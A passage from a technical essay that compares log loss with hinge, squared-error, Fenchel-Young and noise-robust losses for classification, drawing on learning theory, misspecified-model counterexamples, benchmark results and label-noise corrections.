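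These results aren't specific to log loss either. Zhong proves that the square root applies to all losses in broad groups of smooth surrogates, so switching from log loss to another of them can change only the constant and the gap. Mao and colleagues also cover the loss 1 − q, where q is the probability given to the class that occurred. This loss is not proper, but that doesn't matter to a user who only wants the most probable class. If the gaps are zero, its excess error rate is at most K times its excess loss, where K is the number of classes. With two classes and an excess loss of 0.0002, the excess error is at most 0.04 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the same excess log loss. With 1,000 classes, the bound rises to 20 points, while the bound for log loss is still 2.

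## The case that log loss has no special standing

Learning theory gives users a reason to accept log loss if they want few errors, but it provides similar guarantees for several other losses. Some researchers go further and argue that log loss has no special standing. Their case is strongest for users who want only the predicted class.

### Vapnik's principle

In the 1990s Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of the support vector machine, stated the objection as a general rule that anyone with limited data should solve the problem directly rather than solve a more general one as an intermediate step. Predicting a class only requires finding the most probable one. Training with log loss means estimating the probabilities themselves, which can be much harder. With two classes, η might rise and fall many times as x grows but cross ½ only once. Modeling η then takes many parameters, even though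 the best classifier is a single threshold on x. In the worked comparison with squared error, log loss roughly halved the variance of the estimate but did not reduce the number of classification errors.

The principle is a heuristic with exceptions. Modelling the inputs as well as the labels is an even more general problem, but in Efron's comparison the method that did so needed fewer examples than logistic regression. Solving a more general problem can help if one knows something true about it. The principle also assumes that the user will never need the probabilities. If the costs of errors change after training, the cutoff has to move, and a model that learned only whether each input's probability is above or below ½ can't be used to tell which inputs fall above the new cutoff.

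### Hinge loss

The support vector machine puts the principle into practice with the hinge loss. With labels of +1 and −1 and the margin m = ys, it is

φ(m) = max(0, 1 − m)

For scores between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss at an input is

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 − (2η − 1)s

This is a straight line in s. If η is above ½ it falls until s = 1, and beyond that point the loss rises again because of the cases where the second class occurs. The best score is therefore 1 whenever the first class is more probable and −1 whenever it is less probable:

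| Probability of the first class | Best score under log loss | Best score under hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 |

The best score under log loss reveals the probability, and the best score under hinge loss reveals only the class. In return, hinge loss has a simpler link to errors. A score of zero has an expected hinge loss of 1, and the lowest possible value is 1 − |2η − 1|, so choosing the wrong class adds at least |2η − 1| to the loss. That is exactly the excess error. The excess error rate is therefore at most the excess hinge loss, with no square root. (An excess of 0.02 in one loss isn't comparable to an excess of 0.02 in the other, so this doesn't prove that training on hinge loss gives fewer errors.)

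Hinge loss also ignores examples the model already gets right by a margin m greater than 1, because its slope there is zero, whereas log loss still has a slope of −0.05 at m = 3. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) gives this as the reason a loss with a margin needs fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

But a doctor who treats patients above a 1% risk can't use a classifier trained with hinge loss, because patients with risks of 0.1% and 10% both have a best score of −1. With three or more classes, the Crammer–Singer version of hinge loss can also fail to find the most probable class, as in the example of the photograph with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

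### Squared error in modern networks

Hinge loss once had much the same standing as log loss has now. Hui and Belkin (2020) recall in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* that when support vector machines were most popular, most researchers thought hinge loss was better than squared error for training classifiers. Ryan Rifkin tested this in a 2002 thesis and found the two losses essentially equivalent on a wide range of problems.

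Hui and Belkin compared log loss with squared error on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, where a task is a pairing of a network with a data set. They took networks that other researchers had designed and tuned for log loss, and trained each one with both losses from five random starting points. By their count, squared error was at least as accurate as log loss in 22 of the 28 tasks, including 12 of the 14 language tasks and 7 of the 8 speech tasks. Its results also varied less between starting points in 21 tasks.

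They made some changes for squared error. They raised the learning rate and removed the softmax, so that training pulled the raw score of the right class towards 1 and the other scores towards 0. For most tasks with 42 or more classes, they raised the target for the right class to 15 or 30, and with 1,000 classes they also gave its error 15 times the weight. A selection of the results follows:

| Task | Network | Squared error | Log loss |
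|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two sentences mean the same (accuracy) | LSTM with CNN | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| The same | BERT | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Whether a film review is positive (accuracy) | BERT | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (accuracy) | Transformer-XL | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Transcribing audiobooks (word errors) | VGG with BLSTM | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| The same | Transformer | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs (accuracy) | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
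| The same | EfficientNet | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Many of the differences are too small to matter. On film reviews, squared error was ahead by 0.1 points, while repeated runs with the same loss typically varied by 0.2 or 0.3. The count of 22 also includes ties. The larger differences go both ways, with squared error ahead by 3.8 points on one task and log loss by 2.4 on another. Most of the settings came from earlier work with log loss, which should have favoured log loss, but squared error had extra adjustments on tasks with many classes. The experiment is good evidence that squared error can match log loss in accuracy, and weaker evidence that it is better.

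Hui and Belkin did not compare the quality of the probabilities. They argue that probability quality does not clearly favor log loss, because the probabilities from modern networks are often unreliable.

Opinion remains divided. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, repeats the older view that log loss trains networks faster and gives better results than squared error. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) cites Hui and Belkin's result as one reason to study squared error. It proves that networks trained with squared error can approach the lowest error rate very quickly if η stays away from ½. The proof supports squared error but does not compare it with log loss.

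### The practical argument for log loss

The usual reply is that log loss is easier to minimise. If class y occurs, the log loss is −s_y + ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)). The derivative of the second term with respect to sₖ is exp(sₖ) divided by the sum, which is the softmax probability qₖ. The first term contributes −1 for the class that occurred and nothing for the others. So

∂(log loss)/∂sₖ = qₖ − yₖ

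where yₖ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 otherwise. The gradient is the prediction minus the label. If the model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the photograph shows a cat, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and gradient descent raises the cat's score and lowers the other two.

The earlier comparison at a margin of −10 showed that squared error after a sigmoid hardly corrects the worst mistakes. The reason is an extra factor of p, the probability given to the true label. The squared error over both classes is 2(1 − p)², and the slope of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p), so the slope of the loss is −4p(1 − p)²:

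| Probability given to the true label | Slope of log loss | Slope of squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.004 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.324 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.036 |

At p = 0.001, log loss is 250 times as steep as squared error. If gradient descent adjusted only this score, in tiny steps, squared error would take about 32 times as long as log loss to raise p to one half.

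Log loss is also convex in the scores for any number of classes. Its curvature in any direction v is the variance of a number that equals vₖ with probability qₖ, and a variance can't be negative. Squared error after a sigmoid has negative curvature whenever p is below one third. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) uses the same contrast in second derivatives to explain the preference for log loss in logistic regression.

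Duke University's course notes *Linear Predictors, Part 2* (2021) call convexity and the simple gradient the "true justification" for log loss, and its link with information theory "a bit of a rationalization post facto". The notes also warn that reading the outputs of logistic regression as probabilities is a stretch, since justifying the logistic function requires assumptions about the data.

However, the argument doesn't apply to the squared error that Hui and Belkin used. The problem comes from combining squared error with a sigmoid or softmax, and they removed the softmax because it seemed to impede training. On a raw score, the squared error (sₖ − yₖ)² is convex, and its derivative is 2(sₖ − yₖ), which is again the prediction minus the label, times 2.

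Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, calculated how much this matters in an idealised problem. Each of K classes has a single input, the inputs are at right angles to each other, and a linear model starts with all its weights at zero. They asked how long gradient descent with tiny steps takes to bring the output for the right class up to a fixed level, such as one half. For a class that makes up a share π of the data, the time is proportional to

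- (ln K)/π under log loss
- K/π under squared error after a softmax
- 1/π under squared error on the raw scores.

With 1,000 classes, ln K is about 7, so squared error after a softmax is far slower than log loss, while squared error on raw scores is somewhat faster. But in this problem the right class has the highest score as soon as training begins, whichever loss is used, so the times measure how quickly confidence grows, not how quickly errors fall. In real networks with 1,000 classes, however, Hui and Belkin found that squared error on raw scores sometimes needed more passes through the data than log loss.

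### A family of losses with the same gradient

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, show that the convenient properties of log loss belong to a large family. To construct a member, one chooses a convex function Ω(p) that is larger for more confident predictions. Given the scores, the model predicts whichever p maximises

Σₖ sₖpₖ − Ω(p)

The sum favours classes with high scores, and Ω discourages putting everything on one class. The loss is the amount by which the one-hot label y falls short of the maximum:

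L(s, y) = maxₚ [Σₖ sₖpₖ − Ω(p)] − [Σₖ sₖyₖ − Ω(y)]

Every such loss is convex in the scores, and if Ω is strictly convex its gradient is p − y. The choice of Ω decides how the model turns scores into a prediction. The last column below uses the scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which the softmax turns into 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Ω(p) | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Σ pₖ ln pₖ | log loss | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
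| (4/3) Σ pₖ^1.5 | entmax loss with α = 1.5 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 |
| ½ Σ pₖ² | sparsemax loss | 1, 0, 0 |
| ½ Σ pₖ², with any numbers allowed as predictions | half the squared error on raw scores | 1.95, 0.69, 0 |

Hinge loss also belongs to the family if Ω may depend on the label. For the four losses in the table, Ω is strictly convex and doesn't depend on the label, so the average gradient at an input is p − η, which is zero when the prediction equals the true probabilities. These losses therefore have the same target probabilities as log loss, so their successes are not evidence for Vapnik's principle.

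*Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (Roulet, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several members of the family. A ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, with no settings adjusted for the new losses, reached 76.9% accuracy with log loss, 77.6% with α = 1.5 and 76.1% with the sparsemax loss. Two losses new to the family, based on other measures of the difference between distributions, reached about 72% and 73%. The advantage of α = 1.5 may be slightly inflated, because it was the best of 11 values of α on the same validation images. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens, predicted the next token correctly 48.66% of the time with log loss, 48.70% with α = 1.5 and 46.75% with the sparsemax loss.

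For accuracy, log loss is one good choice among several. The best alternatives beat it by a few points on some tasks, tie with it on many and lose on others. Hui and Belkin found that the results varied by type of data, with log loss slightly ahead on images, but they cautioned against reading much into this because a single network accounted for most of the difference. Using log loss sacrifices little accuracy, though a developer with time to experiment has good reason to try another loss.

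### Very many classes

The softmax needs the exponential of every score, which is expensive if the classes are, say, the million products in an online shop. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*, compare ways to reduce this cost. They ask whether each method is consistent, meaning here that minimising its loss leads to the right top classes and the right ranking. With a million classes and 100 sampled wrong classes per example, the work in the output layer is roughly as follows:

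| Method | Classes or branches to evaluate per example | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact softmax | 1,000,000 | yes |
| Sampled softmax, which sums over the right class and a sample of wrong ones | 101 | as the sample grows |
| Noise-contrastive estimation, which learns to tell the right class from sampled ones | 101 | as the sample grows |
| Hierarchical softmax, which arranges the classes in a tree | about 20 | no |

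Sampled softmax has two kinds of error, a systematic bias and random variation from the sampling. The bias and the variance are both inversely proportional to the number of classes sampled, and both are smaller if the sampling favours wrong classes to which the model assigns relatively high probabilities. The sparsemax and entmax losses don't reduce computation, because finding which classes get a probability of zero requires sorting all the scores.

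In experiments on recommending films, products and places, Pu and colleagues found that these sparse losses did well with simple models but clearly worse than the softmax with more complex ones. They attribute this to wrong classes with a predicted probability of zero, which have a gradient of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The sampling methods' best results were worse than those of the exact softmax, but they often reached competitive results in less time. Pu and colleagues recommend the exact softmax as the default for a moderate number of classes. When there are extremely many, they advise choosing the approximation with the smallest combined bias and variance.

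## Whether the model family must contain the true probabilities

The efficiency theorem for maximum likelihood assumes that some member of the model family gives the true probabilities. The guarantees from learning theory assume only that some member comes close to them. Users can rarely check either assumption, and simple families such as linear classifiers often violate both. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of a book by the econometrician Halbert White, Shalizi grants that a statistician may some day write down a completely correct model, but calls it stupid to assume that this is common.

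People who defend log loss even when the model family does not contain the true probabilities give two reasons. Minimizing it still finds the best approximation in the family, and large networks can approximate almost anything. But the best approximation as measured by log loss can be a very bad classifier.

### What maximum likelihood finds instead

White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that when the family does not contain the true probabilities, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the parameters with the smallest average KL divergence from the truth, provided that these parameters are unique and some regularity conditions hold. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, calls them the "least false" parameters.

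For example, take the earlier model q = σ(θx), with x equal to 1 or 4, but suppose the true probability is 0.731 at both inputs. This could happen if x is the dose of a drug whose effect levels off. The value θ = 1 is right for the low dose and θ = 0.25 for the high dose, but no value is right for both. Two laboratories study the drug. One gives half of its patients each dose, and the other gives 90% of them the low dose:

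| | Half at each dose | 90% at the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Value that the estimate of θ approaches | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Predicted probability at x = 1 (truth: 0.731) | 0.575 | 0.647 |
| Predicted probability at x = 4 (truth: 0.731) | 0.770 | 0.919 |
| Variance by the usual formula | 0.65/n | 3.08/n |
| Actual large-sample variance | 0.72/n | 5.27/n |

The drug works the same way in both laboratories, but their estimates approach different numbers. Hjort points out that this happens whenever the model is wrong and the laboratories choose their inputs differently. If the model family contains the true probabilities, the choice of inputs affects only the precision of the estimate.

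The last two rows differ because the usual formula, 1/(nI), relies on the variance of the score being equal to the curvature of the expected log loss. In a misspecified family the two generally differ. If J is the curvature and K the variance of the score, both at the least false value, the variance of the estimate is

K/(nJ²)

With several parameters this becomes J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n. Statisticians call it the sandwich formula because K stands between two copies of J⁻¹. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derives it with the same straight-line approximation that gives 1/(nI) for a correct model. In the second laboratory, the usual formula gives a standard error about 24% too small. White showed that the standard significance tests are also invalid when the family is misspecified, and gave versions that remain valid.

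The sandwich formula corrects the standard error but not the estimate. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that the formula does not show whether the limiting value is the quantity the analyst wanted. Even if the second laboratory treated a million patients and reported a tiny, correct standard error, its model would still predict 0.919 where the true probability is 0.731.

Misspecification also weakens the argument from efficiency. If the second laboratory trained on squared error, its estimate would approach 0.94 instead of 0.61. The two losses estimate different quantities, so lower variance is no longer a reason to prefer either. Hjort concludes that the optimality theorem for maximum likelihood becomes "less impressive and less interesting". Bayes estimators, however, approach the same value as maximum likelihood even when the model is wrong.

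### Why the closest member can be a poor classifier

Hjort shows that the errors η − q of the least false logistic regression still average to zero if the model has a constant term, and that they also average to zero when multiplied by any of the input variables. With a constant term, the average predicted probability therefore matches the overall frequency of the class. But the predicted class depends on which side of ½ each prediction falls, and these averages don't control that.

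Suppose x is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the first class has these probabilities:

| x | True probability | Closest logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The best classifier predicts the first class only at x = 2, and a linear score can do this. But the true log-odds do not lie on a straight line, and the line that comes closest is above zero at x = 1. Logistic regression therefore predicts the wrong class there, however large the training set. Its error rate is 32.0%, compared with 28.7% for the best classifier.

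So it isn't enough for the family to contain the best classifier. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that even when a family of linear predictors does contain it, minimising a surrogate loss can give an almost arbitrarily wrong result. The paper's remedy is to collect several labels for each input and combine them. With enough labels per input, the majority label in this example would almost always be the second class at x = 0 and x = 1 and the first class at x = 2, and a linear score can fit that pattern.

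Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give a much more extreme example. Here is a version with numbers:

| x | Share of cases | Label | Probability of + after training on log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | + | 0.77 |
| −0.05 | 45% | − | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 45% | + | 0.485 |
| 1 | 5% | − | 0.23 |

The best linear rule predicts + when x is positive, and errs on the 10% of cases at −1 and 1. To see what training does, write the score as wx and count the labels as +1 and −1. The average of label times input is

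0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.055

At w = 0, the slope of the expected loss is therefore −0.055 × φ′(0). A convex, classification-calibrated loss has a negative φ′(0), so this slope is positive and the minimum lies at a negative w. The trained rule predicts − when x is positive, and it is wrong in 90% of cases. A constant term doesn't help, because the data are symmetric about zero. The argument uses only the convexity of log loss and its slope at zero, so hinge, squared and exponential loss fail in the same way.

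The cases at −1 and 1 are few, but they are 20 times as far from zero as the others. To give the right label a probability of 0.95 at x = 0.05, the slope would have to be about 59. The cases at −1 and 1 would then each have a log loss of 59 nats, and the average log loss would be 5.9. The trained rule has w = −1.2 and an average log loss of 0.678. By moving the large groups closer to zero, Ben-David and colleagues can make the best rule's error rate as small as they like while the trained rule's error rate approaches 100%.

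The bound from Mao and colleagues for a restricted family applies to this example but is too loose to limit the error. The labels have no entropy, so the minimizability gap is the whole 0.678 nats, and the bound on excess error is √(2 × 0.678) = 1.16, which is more than 100%.

A user could at least notice that something was wrong, because a log loss of 0.678 is barely better than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts one half. The model's wrong answers in the large groups also have a confidence of only 51.5%. Confident mistakes can't be this common. Any linear family includes the model that always predicts one half, so its best member has a log loss of at most 0.693. Each mistake made with at least 99% confidence has a log loss of at least 4.6 nats, so at most 15% of cases can be such mistakes. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024)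 proves a stronger result, under some conditions on the inputs, that even in a misspecified family the closest member must have a small overall error rate if its weights are large.

Less artificial data reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) studies distributions that spread the inputs more evenly. If the best linear rule has an error rate of OPT, the linear rule with the lowest log loss has an error rate of at most √OPT, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and for some of these distributions it is that high. When the best rule errs on 1% of cases, √OPT is 10%. Ji and colleagues also show that one further round of convex training, with hinge loss, lowers the error rate to roughly OPT.

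### Guarantees that depend on the margin

Ben-David and colleagues then ask how much the choice of loss matters if some linear rule classifies most cases correctly with a margin. Suppose every input vector has a length of at most 1, and some rule with weights of length at most B gives all but a share ν of the cases a margin of at least 1. In the counterexample, a slope of 20 gives the large groups a margin of exactly 1, so B is 20 and ν is 0.1.

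If ν is at least 1/(B + 1), no convex loss has any guarantee. For B = 20, this threshold is 4.8%. If fewer than 4.8% of the cases had been at −1 and 1, the average of label times input would have been positive, and training would have found the right slope.

Below the threshold, training with hinge loss keeps the error rate to at most (B + 1)ν if the good rule's scores lie between −B and B. The good rule has a hinge loss of zero on most cases and at most B + 1 on the rest, so its average loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The trained rule's average loss can't be higher, and each error has a hinge loss of at least 1, so its error rate has the same bound. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no convex loss can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two in the worst case.

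They also derive lower bounds on the worst case for particular losses. The last column uses B = 2,000 and ν = 1/200,000:

| Loss | How the worst case grows with B | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | in proportion to B | 0.5% to 1% |
| Log loss | in proportion to B, up to a logarithmic factor | 0.5% to 8.1% |
| Squared hinge | at least as B² | at least 12.5% |
| Exponential | at least exponentially | at least 12.5% |

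The upper limit on the error rate for log loss comes from the same argument as for hinge loss. Multiplying the good rule's scores by 4.6 gives it an average log loss of at most 0.056, and the trained rule's average is no higher. The loss on each error is at least ln 2, so the trained rule errs on at most 8.1% of cases.

The losses differ in how they treat a case far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Hinge loss and log loss grow in proportion to the distance, squared hinge loss grows with its square, and exponential loss grows exponentially, so a few distant cases can dominate the average. Ben-David and colleagues recommend hinge loss for this reason. For linear rules, their results argue strongly against exponential and squared hinge loss, but less strongly against log loss. The results also describe the worst possible data rather than typical data.

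### When a policy restricts the decisions

Sometimes the restriction comes from a law or a policy. A lender, for example, may have to accept every applicant with a higher income than someone it accepts. The rule limits which sets of applicants the classifier can accept, but the classifier can use any scores that respect that limit. The family is very flexible, but it may still exclude the best classifier.

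Suppose x is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the first class has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy is that a classifier that predicts the first class at some x must also predict it at every larger x. This leaves four possible rules. The table gives the lowest loss that any allowed scores can reach under each of them, counting a score of zero as a prediction of the first class:

| Where the rule predicts the first class | Error rate | Lowest log loss | Lowest hinge loss |
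|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% | 0.601 | 0.667 |
| x = 2 | 66.7% | 0.666 | 0.867 |
| x = 1 and 2 | 80.0% | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Everywhere | 53.3% | 0.570 | 0.733 |

Hinge loss selects the rule with the fewest errors, but log loss does not. Switching the prediction at one input from the second class to the first changes both the error rate there and the lowest expected hinge loss by 1 − 2η. For log loss, the size of the change is ψ(|2η − 1|), where ψ is the function from the bound on excess errors. Because ψ is curved, log loss gives extra weight to inputs where one class is much more probable. Here, being right at x = 0, where η is 0.9, reduces log loss more than being right at both of the other inputs.

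A loss ranks the allowed rules correctly for every source of data only if the change is proportional to 1 − 2η. Of the usual convex losses, only hinge loss meets this condition. If the family contains the best possible classifier, minimizing any other classification-calibrated loss also finds it.

Hinge loss does not always keep this advantage, though. Suppose the probabilities of the first class at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, and the scores must lie on a non-decreasing straight line between −1 and 1. The best allowed rule predicts the first class only at x = 2 and has an error rate of 33.3%. The line with the lowest hinge loss runs from −1 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, so its score at x = 1 is zero. If zero counts as the first class, the error rate is 53.3%. The same wrong prediction occurs without a tie if the middle input is moved to x = 1.2, where the score is 0.2.

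Allowing any non-decreasing function instead of only a straight line solves this problem, and linear programming can still find the minimum. But the guarantee then covers only the exact minimum. Suppose two inputs are equally common, x = 1 always belongs to the first class, x = 2 always belongs to the second, and a positive score predicts the first class. The best error rate a non-decreasing function can achieve is 50%. Scores of −0.01 for x = 1 and 0.01 for x = 2 have an average hinge loss of 1.01, close to the minimum of 1, but misclassify both inputs.

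### Large networks and deliberately simple classifiers

Most of these examples restrict the model to a straight line or something similar, but large neural networks are much more flexible. White also helped show that networks with enough units can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes. Three hidden units are enough to give the four inputs in the counterexample any four scores, and minimising log loss would then lead to no errors. The family also does not have to contain the true probabilities exactly, because the square-root bound guarantees few excess errors if the best member's excess log loss is low enough.

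This is a good reply for large networks, provided training finds a member close to the best one. Ben-David and colleagues object that arguments that rely on ever richer families usually apply only in the limit of unlimited data. With a fixed training set, a more flexible family can come closer to the true probabilities, but choosing the right member from it is harder.

The reply does not help with classifiers that people keep simple on purpose, such as linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information. Even if a probe trained on log loss makes many errors, another linear rule might do better. In the counterexample, training on log loss gives an error rate of 90%, although a linear rule with an error rate of 10% exists. Such a complete failure is less likely for a probe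 because it usually has many activations as inputs, but having many inputs does not make the true log-odds linear.

Small monitors, which check a larger system's outputs using little compute, have a similar limitation. A developer could use a larger monitor, but would lose the savings in compute. Rules for fairness or interpretability are harder to avoid, because they apply whatever the true probabilities are. A bank that must accept equal shares of applicants from two groups can't remove that restriction by collecting more data or training a larger network.

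For these classifiers, the error rate has to be checked directly on new examples. Training the same linear model with hinge loss as well takes little extra computation, since both problems are convex, and a large difference between the two error rates suggests that the family fits badly. A user who needs probabilities can instead follow Hjort's suggestion of giving more weight to the inputs that matter, or of fitting a separate model to each region. The fitted probabilities are then closest to the true ones where the user needs them to be accurate.

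## Whether the training labels and inputs must match those that matter

A large network can approximate the true probabilities only if its training labels follow them. Many labels are wrong, and log loss treats wrong labels the same as right ones. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it recovers the probabilities of the labels as recorded, whether or not they are correct. The training inputs may also differ from those that matter, as when a hospital trains a classifier on young patients and uses it on old ones.

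### Errors at a known rate

Suppose a careless clerk flips each yes-or-no label with probability α, whatever the input. If the true probability is η, the recorded probability is

(1 − α)η + α(1 − η)

With α = 0.2 and η = 0.9, this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Log loss is strictly proper, so the best prediction is 0.74. The predicted class is still right, because flips at a rate below 50% never move a probability across ½. Someone who knows the rate can recover 0.9 by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6.

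Without this correction, decisions with other cutoffs can go wrong. Every recorded probability lies between 20% and 80%, so a doctor who treats patients above a 1% risk would treat everyone. A formula from Reid and Williamson shows that the flips would lead a doctor with a 30% cutoff to needlessly treat patients whose true risk is between 17% and 30%.

Errors that affect one class more than the other can change the predicted class too. Suppose medical records miss 40% of ill patients but never list a healthy patient as ill. A true risk of 0.7 becomes a recorded risk of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is below the cutoff of 0.5, so the model predicts that the patient is healthy. More data from the same records would only bring the prediction closer to 0.42. A user who knows the miss rate can correct for it by dividing the predictions by 0.6 or by lowering the cutoff to 0.3.

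With K classes, the errors are described by a noise matrix T, whose entry Tⱼₖ is the probability that an example of class j gets the label k. The recorded probability of class k is therefore Σⱼ ηⱼTⱼₖ. Forward correction, one of two ways to use the matrix in training, applies it to the model's predictions before computing the log loss. In the medical records example, a predicted risk of q becomes 0.6q, and the expected loss is lowest when 0.6q = 0.42, so the model learns the true risk of 0.7. This works whenever the matrix has an inverse. It has none when the labels of two classes are both flipped exactly 50% of the time, because the labels then carry no information about the true class.

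Backward correction changes the loss so that its average over the possible errors equals the log loss on the true label. For flips at rate α, the corrected loss at margin m is

ln(1 + exp(−m)) − αm/(1 − 2α)

This is still convex but has no lower limit. A network that fits every recorded label, including the wrong ones, can make it arbitrarily negative, so forward correction is safer for very flexible models. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) traces two-class loss correction to Natarajan and colleagues in 2013. Patrini and colleagues extended it to several classes and estimated the matrix from the data.

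Both corrections depend on that estimate. If a hospital thinks its records miss 20% of ill patients when they miss 40%, it will correct 0.42 to 0.53 instead of 0.7. The hospital can get a better estimate by having experts recheck a random sample of the labels.

### Random flips and linear classifiers

Flips below 50% don't change the best class at any input, but they can still badly harm a linear classifier's accuracy. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2008 that for any convex potential function and any flip rate between 0 and ½, there is a data set that some linear rule classifies perfectly with a margin, but on which training with flipped labels gives a classifier that is wrong half the time (as restated in Long and Servedio, 2021, *The perils of being unhinged*). A convex potential function is a convex, smooth loss that never rises as the margin grows, slopes downwards at zero and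 approaches zero for large margins. Log loss and the exponential loss used in boosting are both examples.

Here is a version of their data with numbers. Each input has two coordinates, the true label is always +, and a clerk flips 20% of the labels. (Adding mirror images of the points with the label − would not change the result.)

| Input | Share of cases | Recorded probability of + | Prediction after training on log loss |
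|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 25% | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 50% | 0.8 | 0.49 |

The rule "predict + if the first coordinate is positive" makes no errors, but the trained classifier is wrong at the third input, which makes up half the cases. The classifier would need a weight of about 28 to give that input a probability of 0.8 using the first coordinate alone. The score at (1, 0) would then also be about 28, and each flipped label there would incur a loss of about 28 nats.

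Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, explains the theorem in the same way. When a clerk flips the label of an example that the good rule classifies by a wide margin, the margin becomes a large negative number, and training can reduce the loss by moving away from the good rule. Such an example affects log loss less than exponential loss, as does any example far on the wrong side of the boundary. Freund describes another version of the problem with 21 features, each +1 or −1, where a majority vote of the features always gives the right label. In a quarter of the cases all 21 features agree with the label, and in the rest only 11 do. With either loss, boosting learns this rule perfectly from clean labels but does badly after 10% of them are flipped.

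Reid and Williamson prove a related result that doesn't depend on the model family. They call a loss robust at some η if a prediction that minimises the expected loss before the flips can also minimise it afterwards. No convex proper loss is robust except at η = ½, where flips change nothing. For log loss, this is just the change in the best prediction from 0.9 to 0.74. They caution that their result, which concerns probabilities, is not directly comparable with Long and Servedio's, which concerns the error rate. They also point out that some non-convex strictly proper losses are not robust either, so giving up convexity doesn't by itself keep flips from changing the predicted probabilities.

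The theorem concerns linear classifiers, but many readers concluded from it that convex losses can't cope with label noise. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) reviewed dozens of papers that cite the theorem and found that almost all left out this restriction. They also extended the theorem to proper losses that treat the two classes differently. With some of these losses, the trained classifier can be wrong more than half the time. But when they used the same losses to train decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on Long and Servedio's data, both learned the best possible predictions at every noise level they tried. A decision tree can predict the recorded probability, 0.8, everywhere.

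The flips cause harm because they make the model family misspecified. With clean labels, a linear score can approach the true probabilities by growing without limit in a direction that separates the classes. With flipped labels, the score would have to equal ln 4 ≈ 1.39 at all three inputs, and no linear score does. Forward correction would solve this if the flip rate were known, because the corrected prediction approaches 0.8 at every input as the score grows. So Mansour and colleagues are right that the theorem is no reason to avoid log loss in a flexible model, though it is still a good reason for caution with linear probes and other simple classifiers.

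### Losses that random flips do not affect

Some losses need no correction and no knowledge of the flip rate. Aritra Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2015 and 2017 that it is enough for the loss to be symmetric, which means that its sum over all K possible labels is a constant C, whatever the prediction. Suppose the recorded label is wrong with probability α, and each wrong class is equally likely. If ℓ is the loss on the true label, the losses on the other labels add up to C − ℓ, so the expected loss is

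(1 − α)ℓ + α(C − ℓ)/(K − 1) = (1 − αK/(K − 1))ℓ + αC/(K − 1)

The first term is a positive multiple of the clean loss as long as α is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes, and the second doesn't depend on the model. Training on the noisy labels therefore has the same minimiser as training on the clean ones, in any model family. If some wrong classes are more likely than others, the proofs need extra assumptions, such as that the best classifier has zero loss on clean labels.

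The best-known symmetric loss is absolute error. Up to a constant factor, it equals 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to the label. This is the earlier example of a loss that isn't proper. It is also hard to minimise, because its slope with respect to the label's score is −q(1 − q), which is close to zero when the model gets an example badly wrong. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it also slows learning from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

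Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, lies between log loss and absolute error. For a number r between 0 and 1, it is

(1 − qʳ)/r

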